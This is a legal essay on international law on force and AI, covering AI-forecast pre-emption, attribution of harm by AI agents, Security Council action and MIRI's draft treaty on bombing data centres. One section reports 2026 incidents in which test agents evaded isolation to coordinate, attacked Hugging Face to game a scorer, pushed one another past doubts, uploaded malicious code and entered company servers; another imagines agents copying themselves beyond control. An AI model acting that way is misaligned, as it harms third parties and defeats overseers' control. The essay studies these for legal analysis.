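If AI could predict an attack years in advance, a state might claim a right to prevent it. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), Grimal and Pollard argue that the law should allow a sufficiently advanced system to authorise self-defence against a grave threat that is not imminent. They admit this is controversial and that the law does not generally allow it now.

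A state that in 2021 foresees an attack in 2029 normally has eight years to find another solution, so it can't claim that force is its last resort. Grimal and Pollard answer that an AI might work through every move either side could make, as a chess program does, and find that every alternative to force fails. Force would then already be the last resort in 2021, and acting early might save lives.

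Their test has three stages. The system must first confirm that a rival has made an unlawful threat that will become a grave attack. It must then establish that acting now is the last resort. Finally, it must choose only military targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and consider the aftermath, including whether anyone could rebuild what the action destroyed.

Grimal and Pollard are more cautious about how an AI would act in self-defence. They mainly consider what they call "self-defense by proxy", in which an AI uses propaganda to weaken an enemy, perhaps by provoking the enemy's people to revolt. They largely leave open whether the AI could also order a direct attack. Even the propaganda would be legally doubtful, since inciting the violent overthrow of a foreign government is probably a prohibited intervention. The target could also reasonably regard the propaganda as hostile and become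 more likely to attack.

Roscini objects that the argument mistakes probability for certainty. Chess has two players, 64 squares and fixed rules, but a real conflict has no such limits. Grimal and Pollard acknowledge that the number of variables may be infinite, but expect people to trust AI forecasts once they prove reliable, even without knowing how the system makes them. They add that nobody should judge future systems by failures like the Soviet false alarm of 1983. That is a fair point, but it makes the proposal hard to test, which is Fearon's complaint about "AGI Calvinball". A successful early strike would also leave no way to show that the attack would have come.

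Even if an attack could be forecast with certainty, that alone would not make force necessary. Roscini points out that the state would still have to show that no peaceful measure could prevent the attack, and the further off the attack is, the more time there is to find one. A machine that could really calculate every move eight years ahead should be very good at finding such a measure. If it found none, it would more likely have missed one than have shown that war was inevitable.

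The forecasts would be least reliable against a rival with similar technology. Grimal and Pollard recognise that one AI might bluff another about its owner's plans or weapons, and the exchange could become too fast for people to supervise and leave both systems useless. Two states competing to build AGI would each have the means and a strong reason to mislead the other's system.

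## Harm done by AI systems that no state ordered

In 2026, AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) from four companies broke into other organisations' computers, although nobody had told them to attack those targets. The agents were all taking cybersecurity tests, in which a developer gives a model a practice target to hack. None was an AGI, and nobody died, but the incidents show how an AI system could do serious harm across a border without any government deciding on it. The law on the use of force is hard to apply to such cases because the people who wrote it had governments and armies in mind.

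### What the agents did

The largest incident was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another worked out how to exchange messages in July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

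Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused over this until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The evidence about the agents' aims is good but incomplete, because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

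Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a configuration error left its Claude models connected to the internet during tests, although they had no access according to the test instructions. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. A third stopped when it recognised that its surroundings were real. Anthropic found recklessness and biased reasoning in these cases, but no attempt at concealment.

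Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's incident to a configuration error too. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models entered three companies' servers in May during testing by an outside firm, and reportedly took nothing.

No government publicly treated any of these incidents as an armed attack. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who the attacker was, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dealt with the company's safeguards and monitoring. These were natural reactions to private companies' systems breaking into other private companies. The intrusions exposed data and passwords, which would not normally amount to force even if a state had been responsible.

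### Whether damage that nobody intended is force

Suppose AI agents that a company is testing get into the control systems of a foreign power grid. The electricity fails for four days in winter and 60 people die. Nobody at the company or in its government wanted this. If a state had done it deliberately, it would very probably be a use of force and perhaps an armed attack.

Buchan himself says that most scholars who have considered the question think a state breaks Article 2(4) only if it intends to use force, though they disagree about what it must intend. On the strictest view, the state must hit the particular target it was aiming at. On the most common view, it must intend to use force against the particular state it hits, so a missile that strays into a third country does not break the rule. On the loosest view, it need only intend to use force against somebody. The blackout is not a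 use of force on any of these views.

Buchan rejects all three and argues for objective responsibility, under which a state answers for the forcible effects it causes, whether or not it intended them. One of his examples is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia. The United States blamed the bombing on an outdated map. Scholars who require intention point out that China did not accuse the United States of breaking Article 2(4). Buchan replies that China called the bombing a transgression of international law "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the Charter. These statements offer some support for his view, but he acknowledges that the governments might have been condemning carelessness.

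His better evidence comes from recent statements on hacking. Australia and New Zealand consider whether a cyber operation's effects were "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union refers to expected effects. These statements show that a state need not have wanted the damage. But they concern operations that states chose to carry out, so they offer less guidance on a test that was meant to stay in the laboratory.

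Objective responsibility could make a state answer for every freak accident, so Buchan limits it by requiring causation. A state is responsible only if the damage would not have happened without its conduct and a reasonable state in its position could have foreseen it. For example, a state is responsible if it flies a surveillance drone into a forecast storm and the drone crashes on a foreign village, but not if the forecast was good and the storm came without warning. A state that releases an AI system without being reasonably confident of what it will do is responsible for almost any damage that follows, because almost any damage was foreseeable.

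Buchan distinguishes foreseeability from negligence, because a state that took every reasonable precaution may still be responsible for damage it could foresee. In most of his examples the two standards give the same answer, because thorough testing also makes the damage unforeseeable. They differ when a known risk remains despite the precautions. His example is a covert AI program like Stuxnet that is planted in a nuclear facility's isolated network and accidentally released onto the internet by a technician.

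He also considers software that a state builds only to copy data but that learns to delete data or shut down networks. He thought the technology had not reached that stage, but the incidents of 2026 have brought it much closer, since one of Anthropic's models deleted a real company's records and OpenAI's agents found their own targets. A government that now gave similar agents a route to the internet could hardly say that a break-in was unforeseeable. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, similarly argues that a state can't easily call manipulation by outsiders a surprise, because methods such as poisoning a model's training data are so well known.

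The "but for" test of causation has a gap that matters more as AI agents multiply. If two states' systems attack the same grid at once, and either attack alone would have blacked it out, then under a strict version of the test neither state caused the blackout, because it would still have happened if only the other had attacked. Some scholars propose a test that would treat both states as causes, but Buchan finds little sign that international courts have adopted it.

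### Whether an accident can be an armed attack

Even if the blackout was a use of force, the victim may respond with force only if the blackout was also an armed attack. Katie Johnston, in an article in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), argues that AI changes little here, even if it is fully autonomous. The definition of an armed attack does not require a mental element such as fault or intention, so it makes no difference whether a person or a machine started the attack, or whether either was mistaken. Using AI doesn't change the scale and effects of an attack either. In her view, most of the difficult questions about AI fall under other rules, above all those on attribution, and the standards in the law on the use of force should not change in anticipation of the answers.

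An advantage of Johnston's view is that a victim need not prove what went on inside a government or a neural network. But the International Court of Justice has sometimes considered motives. It declined to decide whether Nicaragua's incursions into its neighbours were armed attacks partly because it knew little about their "possible motivations". In the oil platforms case, it remarked that nobody had shown that a mine which hit an American-flagged tanker was meant for American ships. The remark about the mine may have been about whether the United States was the victim, but the Court's reasoning about Nicaragua's incursions is harder to reconcile with Johnston's view.

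Her view would not let the victim of every deadly accident go to war, because force must also be necessary. If the responsible government shuts the agents down within an hour and helps to restore the power, the victim has nothing left to defend against, and bombing that government would be an unlawful reprisal. If the government lets the agents continue after the victim has asked it to stop them, force may become necessary. The government has by then also made a deliberate choice, so the dispute about intention matters less.

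### Whose act it was

Before such harm can justify force against a state, the victim has to show that the conduct is attributable to that state. The usual rules on attribution are in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, which deal with the conduct of people and institutions. The simplest way to apply them to an AI agent is therefore to treat it as a tool of whoever was running it.

A state is responsible for what its own organs do, including its army, intelligence services and ministries, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Marques applies the same rule to AI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in one of the 2026 incidents, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Nothing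 suggests that these amounted to force. But if the model had blacked out a foreign grid, Britain could not have denied responsibility on the grounds that nobody at the institute had ordered it.

A private company's conduct does not normally count as the state's, even if the state licenses the company, subsidises it and buys its products. It does count if the law gives the company governmental powers and the company is using them, as when a private firm runs a prison, or if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The Nicaragua judgment set a high standard for control. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, but the Court did not treat their abuses as American acts, because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. An ordinary defence contract gives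 a ministry much less influence over an AI company than the United States had over the contras.

If a ministry told a company to attack a foreign grid, the attack would plainly be the state's. The result is different if the ministry asked for a safe test and the AI agents escaped, because under the Commission's commentary a state that gives a contractor lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that the contractor will carry them out unlawfully. The same accident would therefore be the state's act if a government institute ran the test, but probably not if a contractor did, which gives governments a reason to outsource dangerous tests. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* points out that a state may also be responsible at an earlier stage, for failing to ensure that the military AI it develops or acquires complies with international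 law. This is only a partial remedy, since it would not cover a commercial model that the state had neither developed nor acquired.

A state can also make private conduct its own afterwards. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it. The International Court of Justice held that this made the continuing occupation Iran's act, although the initial seizure had not been. Under the Commission's articles, the state has to acknowledge the conduct and adopt it as its own, so approval alone is not enough. A government would probably meet this test if it kept the agents in the grid and demanded concessions for removing them, but probably not if it merely said its rival deserved the blackout.

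| Who ran the agents that caused the blackout | Whose act it is | What the victim may do |
|---|---|---|
| A state's army, spy agency or testing institute | The state's, even if the agents departed from their task | Countermeasures if the state broke a rule; self-defence if it was an armed attack and force is still necessary |
| A company, on a state's instructions to attack | The state's | The same |
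| A company, for its own purposes | No state's | Ask the host to stop it; countermeasures if the host failed in its own duties |
| A company, but a state then adopts the attack | The state's, as far as it adopts it | As for a state's own act |
| Nobody, because the agents have escaped all control | No state's, unless a state's conduct caused the escape | Ask every host for help; a right to use force is doubtful |

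### When the victim does not know who attacked

Identifying who ran the AI agents behind an attack can take longer than a government is willing to wait. OpenAI's timeline shows agents running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack but could not name the attacker. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) dates OpenAI's admission to 21 July, ten days after those commands, even though the company came forward by itself.

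RAND simulated a much worse case in an exercise described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025). Players advised the American president after a cyberattack of unknown origin killed 26 people in Los Angeles. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

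Over four runs, the players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. They said that an attack by China would be an act of war and would call for an assertive response to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China to help quickly lock down networks before the AI spread. They did not think the United States could do both. Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming also inclined them towards aggressive action, so the pressure to act would be greatest when they had little evidence.

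The players were giving policy advice, not a legal opinion. In law, a state that uses force has to prove who attacked it. In the oil platforms case, the United States blamed Iran for a missile that hit a tanker near Kuwait, and the Court found the evidence insufficient. A president who bombed China because it was the likeliest suspect would be in a weak legal position, and in this scenario would also have bombed the wrong party. The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A government can take those steps at home immediately, without proving who attacked it.

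### What the host state owes its neighbours

If a private company's agents caused the blackout, the state where the company operates may still have breached its own duty under international law. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, but in the 1949 Corfu Channel judgment the International Court of Justice found that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. It held that a state may not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

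Lawyers call the effort this requires due diligence. A state must do what it reasonably can, but it is not in breach merely because it fails to prevent harm. Just Security suggests that states arguably owe this duty when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory, and that it covers harm from malfunctions as well as misuse. But the United States and Israel have both doubted that governments have accepted due diligence as a general legal obligation in cyberspace.

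If the duty exists, whether a host breached it depends largely on what the host knew. After the public reports of 2026, no government with a frontier AI company on its territory can claim not to have known that agents might escape from a test. But Albania knew about a particular minefield, which is more specific than knowing that some test may go wrong. It would be reasonable to expect the host to require companies to isolate dangerous tests and report escapes, since a government can't stop an attack it doesn't know about. Arnold and Llerena argue that the Hugging Face incident shows the need for stronger information-sharing requirements.

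Once the victim calls with evidence that the agents are running in a particular data centre, the host has the specific knowledge that Albania had. The host would then have to order the company to cut them off. If it did nothing for a week while people died, the victim would have a strong claim for compensation and could take countermeasures. The victim would still have no automatic right to use force, because the host would have failed to stop an attack, not carried one out.

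### When the host is "unwilling or unable"

Some governments argue that a state may use force on another state's territory against a non-state attacker, such as a terrorist group, if the host state is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat. The United States made this argument to the Security Council in 2014 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent.

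Supporters point out that Article 51 refers to an armed attack without specifying that the attacker must be a state. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council recognised the right of self-defence in resolutions that did not name a state as the attacker. People in the state under attack also need protection just as much when the attackers have no government behind them.

Opponents, including Mexico and Brazil, object that the theory exposes a state to bombing even if it has attacked nobody. The victim also usually decides for itself whether the host has done enough, and strong states are far more likely to judge weak ones this way than the reverse. In its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice described self-defence as a response to an armed attack by one state against another, though several judges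 disagreed. A year later, in a case between Congo and Uganda, the Court left open whether there is a right of self-defence against large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

The "unwilling or unable" theory would not easily cover a company whose test had gone wrong. The theory arose from cases in which armed groups had killed people deliberately and intended to do so again, while the company would presumably be trying to stop its agents. If the host state was also cooperating, it would be neither unwilling nor, in most cases, unable to act. The victim state would have its strongest case against a host that refused to let anyone switch off the servers. Even then, it would be extending a disputed theory from armed groups to industrial accidents, and no government has openly claimed that the theory covers such accidents.

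### A system that nobody controls

In the hardest case, the agents have copied themselves to rented servers in several countries, and the company that made them can no longer shut them down. They keep attacking the grid, and no person or government directs them.

Even if an armed attack has no mental element, as Johnston holds, it still needs an attacker. Someone who accepts Johnston's view could say that the agents themselves are the attackers, but the existing debate is about whether self-defence extends from states to groups of people, so treating software as a third kind of attacker would be a large step. States have tended to see runaway machines as accidents. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada billed the Soviet Union and eventually received 3 million Canadian dollars. The precedent is limited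 because the debris killed nobody and the danger ended when it landed, whereas the agents would still be active.

At present, a system outside everyone's control probably can't be an attacker in law. The government of its maker's country may be responsible if that government ran the system and could foresee its escape, or if it failed to supervise the company that made it. But a strike would hit the countries where copies of the system now run, and neither fault makes those countries responsible.

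Those countries can solve the legal problem by agreeing to let the victim act or by switching off the servers themselves. They would often have good reason to, since the agents might attack them next. If a host refuses, the victim could try to hack the servers and delete the copies. This might breach the host's sovereignty, but the plea of necessity could excuse it if its strict conditions were met. In 1967, the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, and British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn off its oil. Nobody protested, and the International Law Commission later cited the episode when it discussed necessity. It is only a partial precedent, though, because the wreck lay outside any state's territory.

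In the Corfu Channel case, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, three weeks after the explosions there. The Court held that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty, even though Albania had failed in its duty and the mines were deadly. Bombing a data centre would be much harder to defend than removing mines, because most lawyers think that necessity can't excuse a use of force. The victim state would have to rely on the "unwilling or unable" theory and persuade other states that software can commit an armed attack.

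The victim state would also have to show that bombing would work. Suppose an AI system has copies on 1,000 servers in 20 countries, and air strikes destroy 95% of them. If the remaining 50 copies double every day, there will be more than 1,000 again within five days. Force that can't end the danger is hard to call necessary. Finding the last copies would also require help from all 20 governments, including those whose data centres the victim had just bombed.

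## Force authorised by the Security Council or by treaty

Self-defence requires an armed attack, so it gives states no clear right to stop an unfinished AGI project or a system that nobody controls. The UN Security Council can authorise force against anything it considers a threat to the peace, without having to find an attack or an attacker. Some people who fear superintelligence want a treaty instead, in which states would agree in advance to destroy data centres that broke its rules.

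### What the Security Council could order

Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Council put increasing pressure on a state.

| Article | What the Council may do | What this could mean for an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | Find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression | Declare that a secret training run threatens the peace |
| 40 | Call for provisional measures | Tell the government to pause the run while inspectors visit |
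| 41 | Order measures short of force | Ban chip sales to the country, freeze assets or cut data links |
| 42 | Take military action | Authorise states to destroy the data centre |

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and a state can pose one without breaking any law. In 2014 the Council found that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa threatened international peace and security. It appealed for help and imposed no coercive measures, but the finding shows that a threat does not require hostile intent. The Council could therefore act if a company was about to lose control of its AI.

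Article 42 allows the Council to use force if it considers that measures short of force "would be inadequate", so during an intelligence explosion it would not have to wait for sanctions to fail. The Charter's drafters expected members to place troops at the Council's disposal, but no state ever made the necessary agreement, so the Council instead authorises willing states to act. In 1990, for example, it let them use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. A state has no right of self-defence against force that the Council has authorised.

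### The Council's record on weapons

In January 1992 the Council's members declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatened international peace and security. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, the Council required every state to adopt laws to keep such weapons from terrorists and other private groups. The Council can therefore impose general rules without a treaty, and could in principle require all governments to license large AI training runs.

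The Security Council's response to Iran's nuclear programme is the closest precedent for an order to stop one country's AI project. In July 2006 the Council used Article 40 to demand that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, and that December it imposed sanctions under Article 41. Iran replied that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it a right to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. But under the Charter, members' duty to carry out Council decisions overrides their rights and duties under other treaties. A country that the Council ordered to halt a training run could not refuse on the ground that no treaty bans AGI.

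The Council has never authorised force simply to stop a state from acquiring a weapon. The nearest case is Iraq, which had to disarm under the 1991 ceasefire terms. When Iraq obstructed inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed it in December 1998, relying on earlier resolutions. Russia and China objected. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the research organisation MIRI, lists this bombing among its precedents, along with Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran. These cases show that states are willing to attack weapons programmes, but the Council authorised none of the attacks.

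Measures short of force have had mixed results. North Korea kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions that began in 2006, and in May 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions. When UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, both countries refused to recognise them. After decades of work on nuclear proliferation, the permanent members can no longer agree about it, and they would probably find it even harder to agree on AI, which they all want to develop.

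### The veto and the General Assembly

A member of the Council that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, but not when it votes on measures under Chapter VII. The United States and China can therefore each veto any such measures against their own AI projects. They can also veto measures against other countries, so the United States could protect American companies' data centres in the Gulf, and China could protect a project in a friendly state. The Council could authorise force only against a country that no permanent member wanted to protect, and the leading AI projects are not in such countries.

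If a veto blocks the Council, the matter can go to the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote. This happened after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Within a week, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw, but the demand was not binding and Russia ignored it.

The Assembly claimed a larger role in its *Uniting for Peace* resolution of 1950, which says that it may recommend collective measures when the Council is deadlocked. The resolution provides for recommending armed force only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. An unfinished AGI would normally be at most a threat to the peace, for which the resolution provides only milder measures. Most lawyers also think that an Assembly recommendation cannot make an otherwise illegal attack lawful.

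The General Assembly could still recommend that states stop selling chips to a country, or ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, as it did on nuclear weapons. An opinion on whether states may attack a superintelligence project would not be binding, but it would make a weak legal claim harder to defend.

### The airstrike proposal

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in *TIME* magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. He wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not joined. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that MAIM sets its red line too late, and quotes Yudkowsky's sentence as an earlier plan for stopping AI projects by force.

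Yudkowsky believes that a superintelligence built anywhere would probably kill everyone, and that a ban covering only most countries would therefore just delay the disaster. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he compares the force he has in mind to ordinary law enforcement, which people can predict and avoid by obeying the rules. He rejects violence by individuals, partly because if someone attacked one company, others would buy the chips and carry on.

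Yudkowsky gives the hypothetical example of North Korea stealing chips and building a data centre that nobody can monitor. He argues that the great powers should tell North Korea plainly that they are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it shuts the site down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but he would accept that risk. He wants the warning to be blunt because wars have started when one side misread another's intentions, as Saddam Hussein is thought to have done before he invaded Kuwait.

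Clear warnings make miscalculation less likely, but the comparison with law enforcement leaves out authority. A government may punish people who live under its jurisdiction even if they never agreed to its laws. States that sign a treaty have no such authority over a state that does not. The Security Council comes closest to having it over North Korea, because North Korea accepted the Council's powers when it joined the UN.

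### The draft agreement

MIRI published its draft agreement in November 2025. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings. These limits avoid the need to define AGI, because inspectors can count chips and estimate operations.

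The two limits work together. At the chip speed given in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text published with a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, 16 H100s running at full speed would take about two years to reach the ceiling. A hidden cluster of 1,600 would take about a week. An accused government would have five days to explain itself and, if the agreement's governing council ordered an inspection, 24 hours to admit the inspectors, so the procedure could take about as long as the hidden cluster would need to reach the ceiling.

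In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), this governing council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus. Short-notice inspections need its approval, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites, though each could still use its intelligence services to check on the other. The text published with the book instead has a fifteen-member council that approves inspections by majority vote. That would give the great powers less protection from inspectors, and probably less reason to sign.

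Article XII sets the rules on force. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits, a member may sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb the site. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and stop once the danger has passed. It may not use the operation to annex territory or overthrow a government.

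These are sensible limits, but each member decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough, and the governing council reviews the attack only afterwards. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, the council could find the attack unjustified only if the United States agreed.

The agreement's ceiling is also a poor guide to when force is necessary. MIRI set it low because nobody knows how much computing power would be dangerous. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the ceiling allows, and people have used the model since January 2025 without catastrophe. Parties can treat a training run of that size as a serious violation, but it is very weak evidence that an attack is coming.

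### What parties can agree to

A state may let inspectors into its data centres, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention let them into chemical plants. It is less clear whether a state can agree now to a bombing it may oppose later. Some lawyers argue that consent given in a treaty is still consent, so the attack would not breach the ban on force. Others reply that the ban on aggression is one of the few rules that no treaty can override, and that force becomes aggression once the government objects.

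The African Union's founding treaty is the best-known example of consent in advance. It gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In December 2015 the Union threatened to send 5,000 troops to Burundi on this basis. Burundi's president said his country would fight them, and the Union's leaders decided not to send troops without his consent.

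A state that invokes a treaty right to use force may also stay after it intervenes, as Turkey did in Cyprus. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to "take action" with the sole aim of restoring the constitutional order it had created. Turkey cited this right when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there. MIRI's ban on annexation and regime change addresses this problem, but the Cyprus treaty also limited the purpose of any action, and Turkish troops stayed anyway.

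MIRI mentions alternatives that would be easier to defend. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either permanently disable the other's chips. They could also require chips to have licences that both governments must renew, or keep important equipment in a third country that could confiscate it. A state that accepted such an arrangement would have agreed to a specific, limited shutdown that would not require bombing. But a rival could use the switch in a crisis, or hackers could find it.

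### Why a treaty cannot authorise attacks on outsiders

Article XII of the draft also covers states that never joined. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. The draft's members could promise not to call one another's attacks aggression, but an outsider would keep its rights to be free from attack and to defend itself. Yudkowsky has conceded that most agreements bind only their members and that his proposal would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's raid on Osirak as a precedent, but the Security Council condemned that raid.

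The draft invokes self-defence under Article 51 in an attempt to solve the problem. It states that the speed and scale of the danger may require pre-emptive action. But states cannot widen their right of self-defence against outsiders by agreement among themselves.

A member that withdrew would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it would still be open to attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea, which had withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty before its first nuclear test. But those sanctions came from the Security Council, whose authority over North Korea did not depend on that treaty.

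If the United States and China did agree on a ban, they would have a better legal option, which is to ask the Security Council to authorise force against a state outside the treaty. Neither would be likely to veto it, but they would need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. The draft treaty could make the Council's approval a condition of any such attack. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's fears would object that a Russian veto could then protect a project that might kill everyone. That is a serious argument for breaking the law in an extreme case, but it does not show that a treaty would make the attack lawful.

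In *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence*, an early law article, Castel and Castel expected powerful states to reject a ban. They preferred joint research, with superintelligence treated as the common heritage of mankind, like the deep seabed, and developed only under licence from an international authority. They did not propose force against a state that went ahead without a licence, so their plan leaves open how to stop such a state, which Yudkowsky wanted to do with airstrikes.

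### Whether inspectors could tell what they were looking at

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost the same, so inspectors would have to examine the systems closely. AI is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so these inspections would reveal far more than whether a country was complying. Nuclear inspections pose less of this problem, because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

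They expect AI to make other weapons harder to identify too. A cargo ship that steers itself could carry missiles and look like any other cargo ship. But governments can make military equipment more distinctive. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they were putting the missiles in hardened underground silos while space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could tell them apart.

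Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to do something similar for AI. Members would put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on separate hardware and audit one another. Outsiders would have to adopt the same standards to get advanced technology. The proposal is modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members refused to sell sensitive nuclear technology to India until they granted it an exemption in 2008. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets.

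The cartel would punish outsiders by withholding technology, which is much easier to justify legally than bombing them. But it would separate military AI from civilian AI without stopping either, so a company could still build AGI for commercial use. It would also have to reverse current practice, since armed forces often buy the same services as everyone else. A state could also hide a military system by leaving out the watermark.

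Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel would work only if the first country to reach AGI did not gain a large enough advantage to eliminate its rivals, and if nobody could keep a lead secret for long. Otherwise the temptation to cheat would be too strong. Their proposal therefore suits a world in which AGI spreads gradually. It would fail if one country could gain a decisive lead, which is the case that leads others to consider force.

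Vaynman and Volpe think that AI lacks the choke points of other technologies, but MIRI argues that it can be controlled through its hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. MIRI is right about new chips, and counting chips also reveals less than inspecting a model would. But MIRI also reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that needs 16 chips today would need less than one chip three years from now.

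For this reason MIRI would also ban some AI research, though such a ban is much harder to verify. It suggests interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, and estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 relevant people. That number is manageable if governments cooperate, but a small secret group working on a new method could easily escape notice.

### Where diplomacy stands

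No government has adopted anything like MIRI's draft, and MIRI says the political will for it does not yet exist. It suggests starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, followed by regular contact between officials and advance notice of large training runs.

The channel that the American and Chinese leaders asked for in May 2026 would be a step of this kind. In August, CNAS judged that prospects for AI diplomacy between the two countries had improved since the summit, and recommended putting AGI on the agenda. But the leaders' instruction was only to arrange talks, and it did not commit either country to limit AGI or refrain from attacking the other's projects.

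Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks could reduce false alarms, but the four subjects do not include the use of force against a state that ignores the compact.

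The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, left out military uses. Its December 2024 resolution on AI in the military domain affirmed that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to military AI systems throughout their life cycle. The Charter's ban on force therefore covers an attack carried out with AI, but the resolution does not address whether a state may attack another to stop it from building AGI. The Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons deal mainly with human control and the conduct of war.

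A promise not to attack data centres might be easier to negotiate than rules on when to bomb them. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites every January. The United States and China could make a similar agreement for large data centres without defining AGI or agreeing on how dangerous it is. Each would have to tell the other where its most important sites were. Supporters of MAIM would also object that the agreement would remove the threat they rely on.
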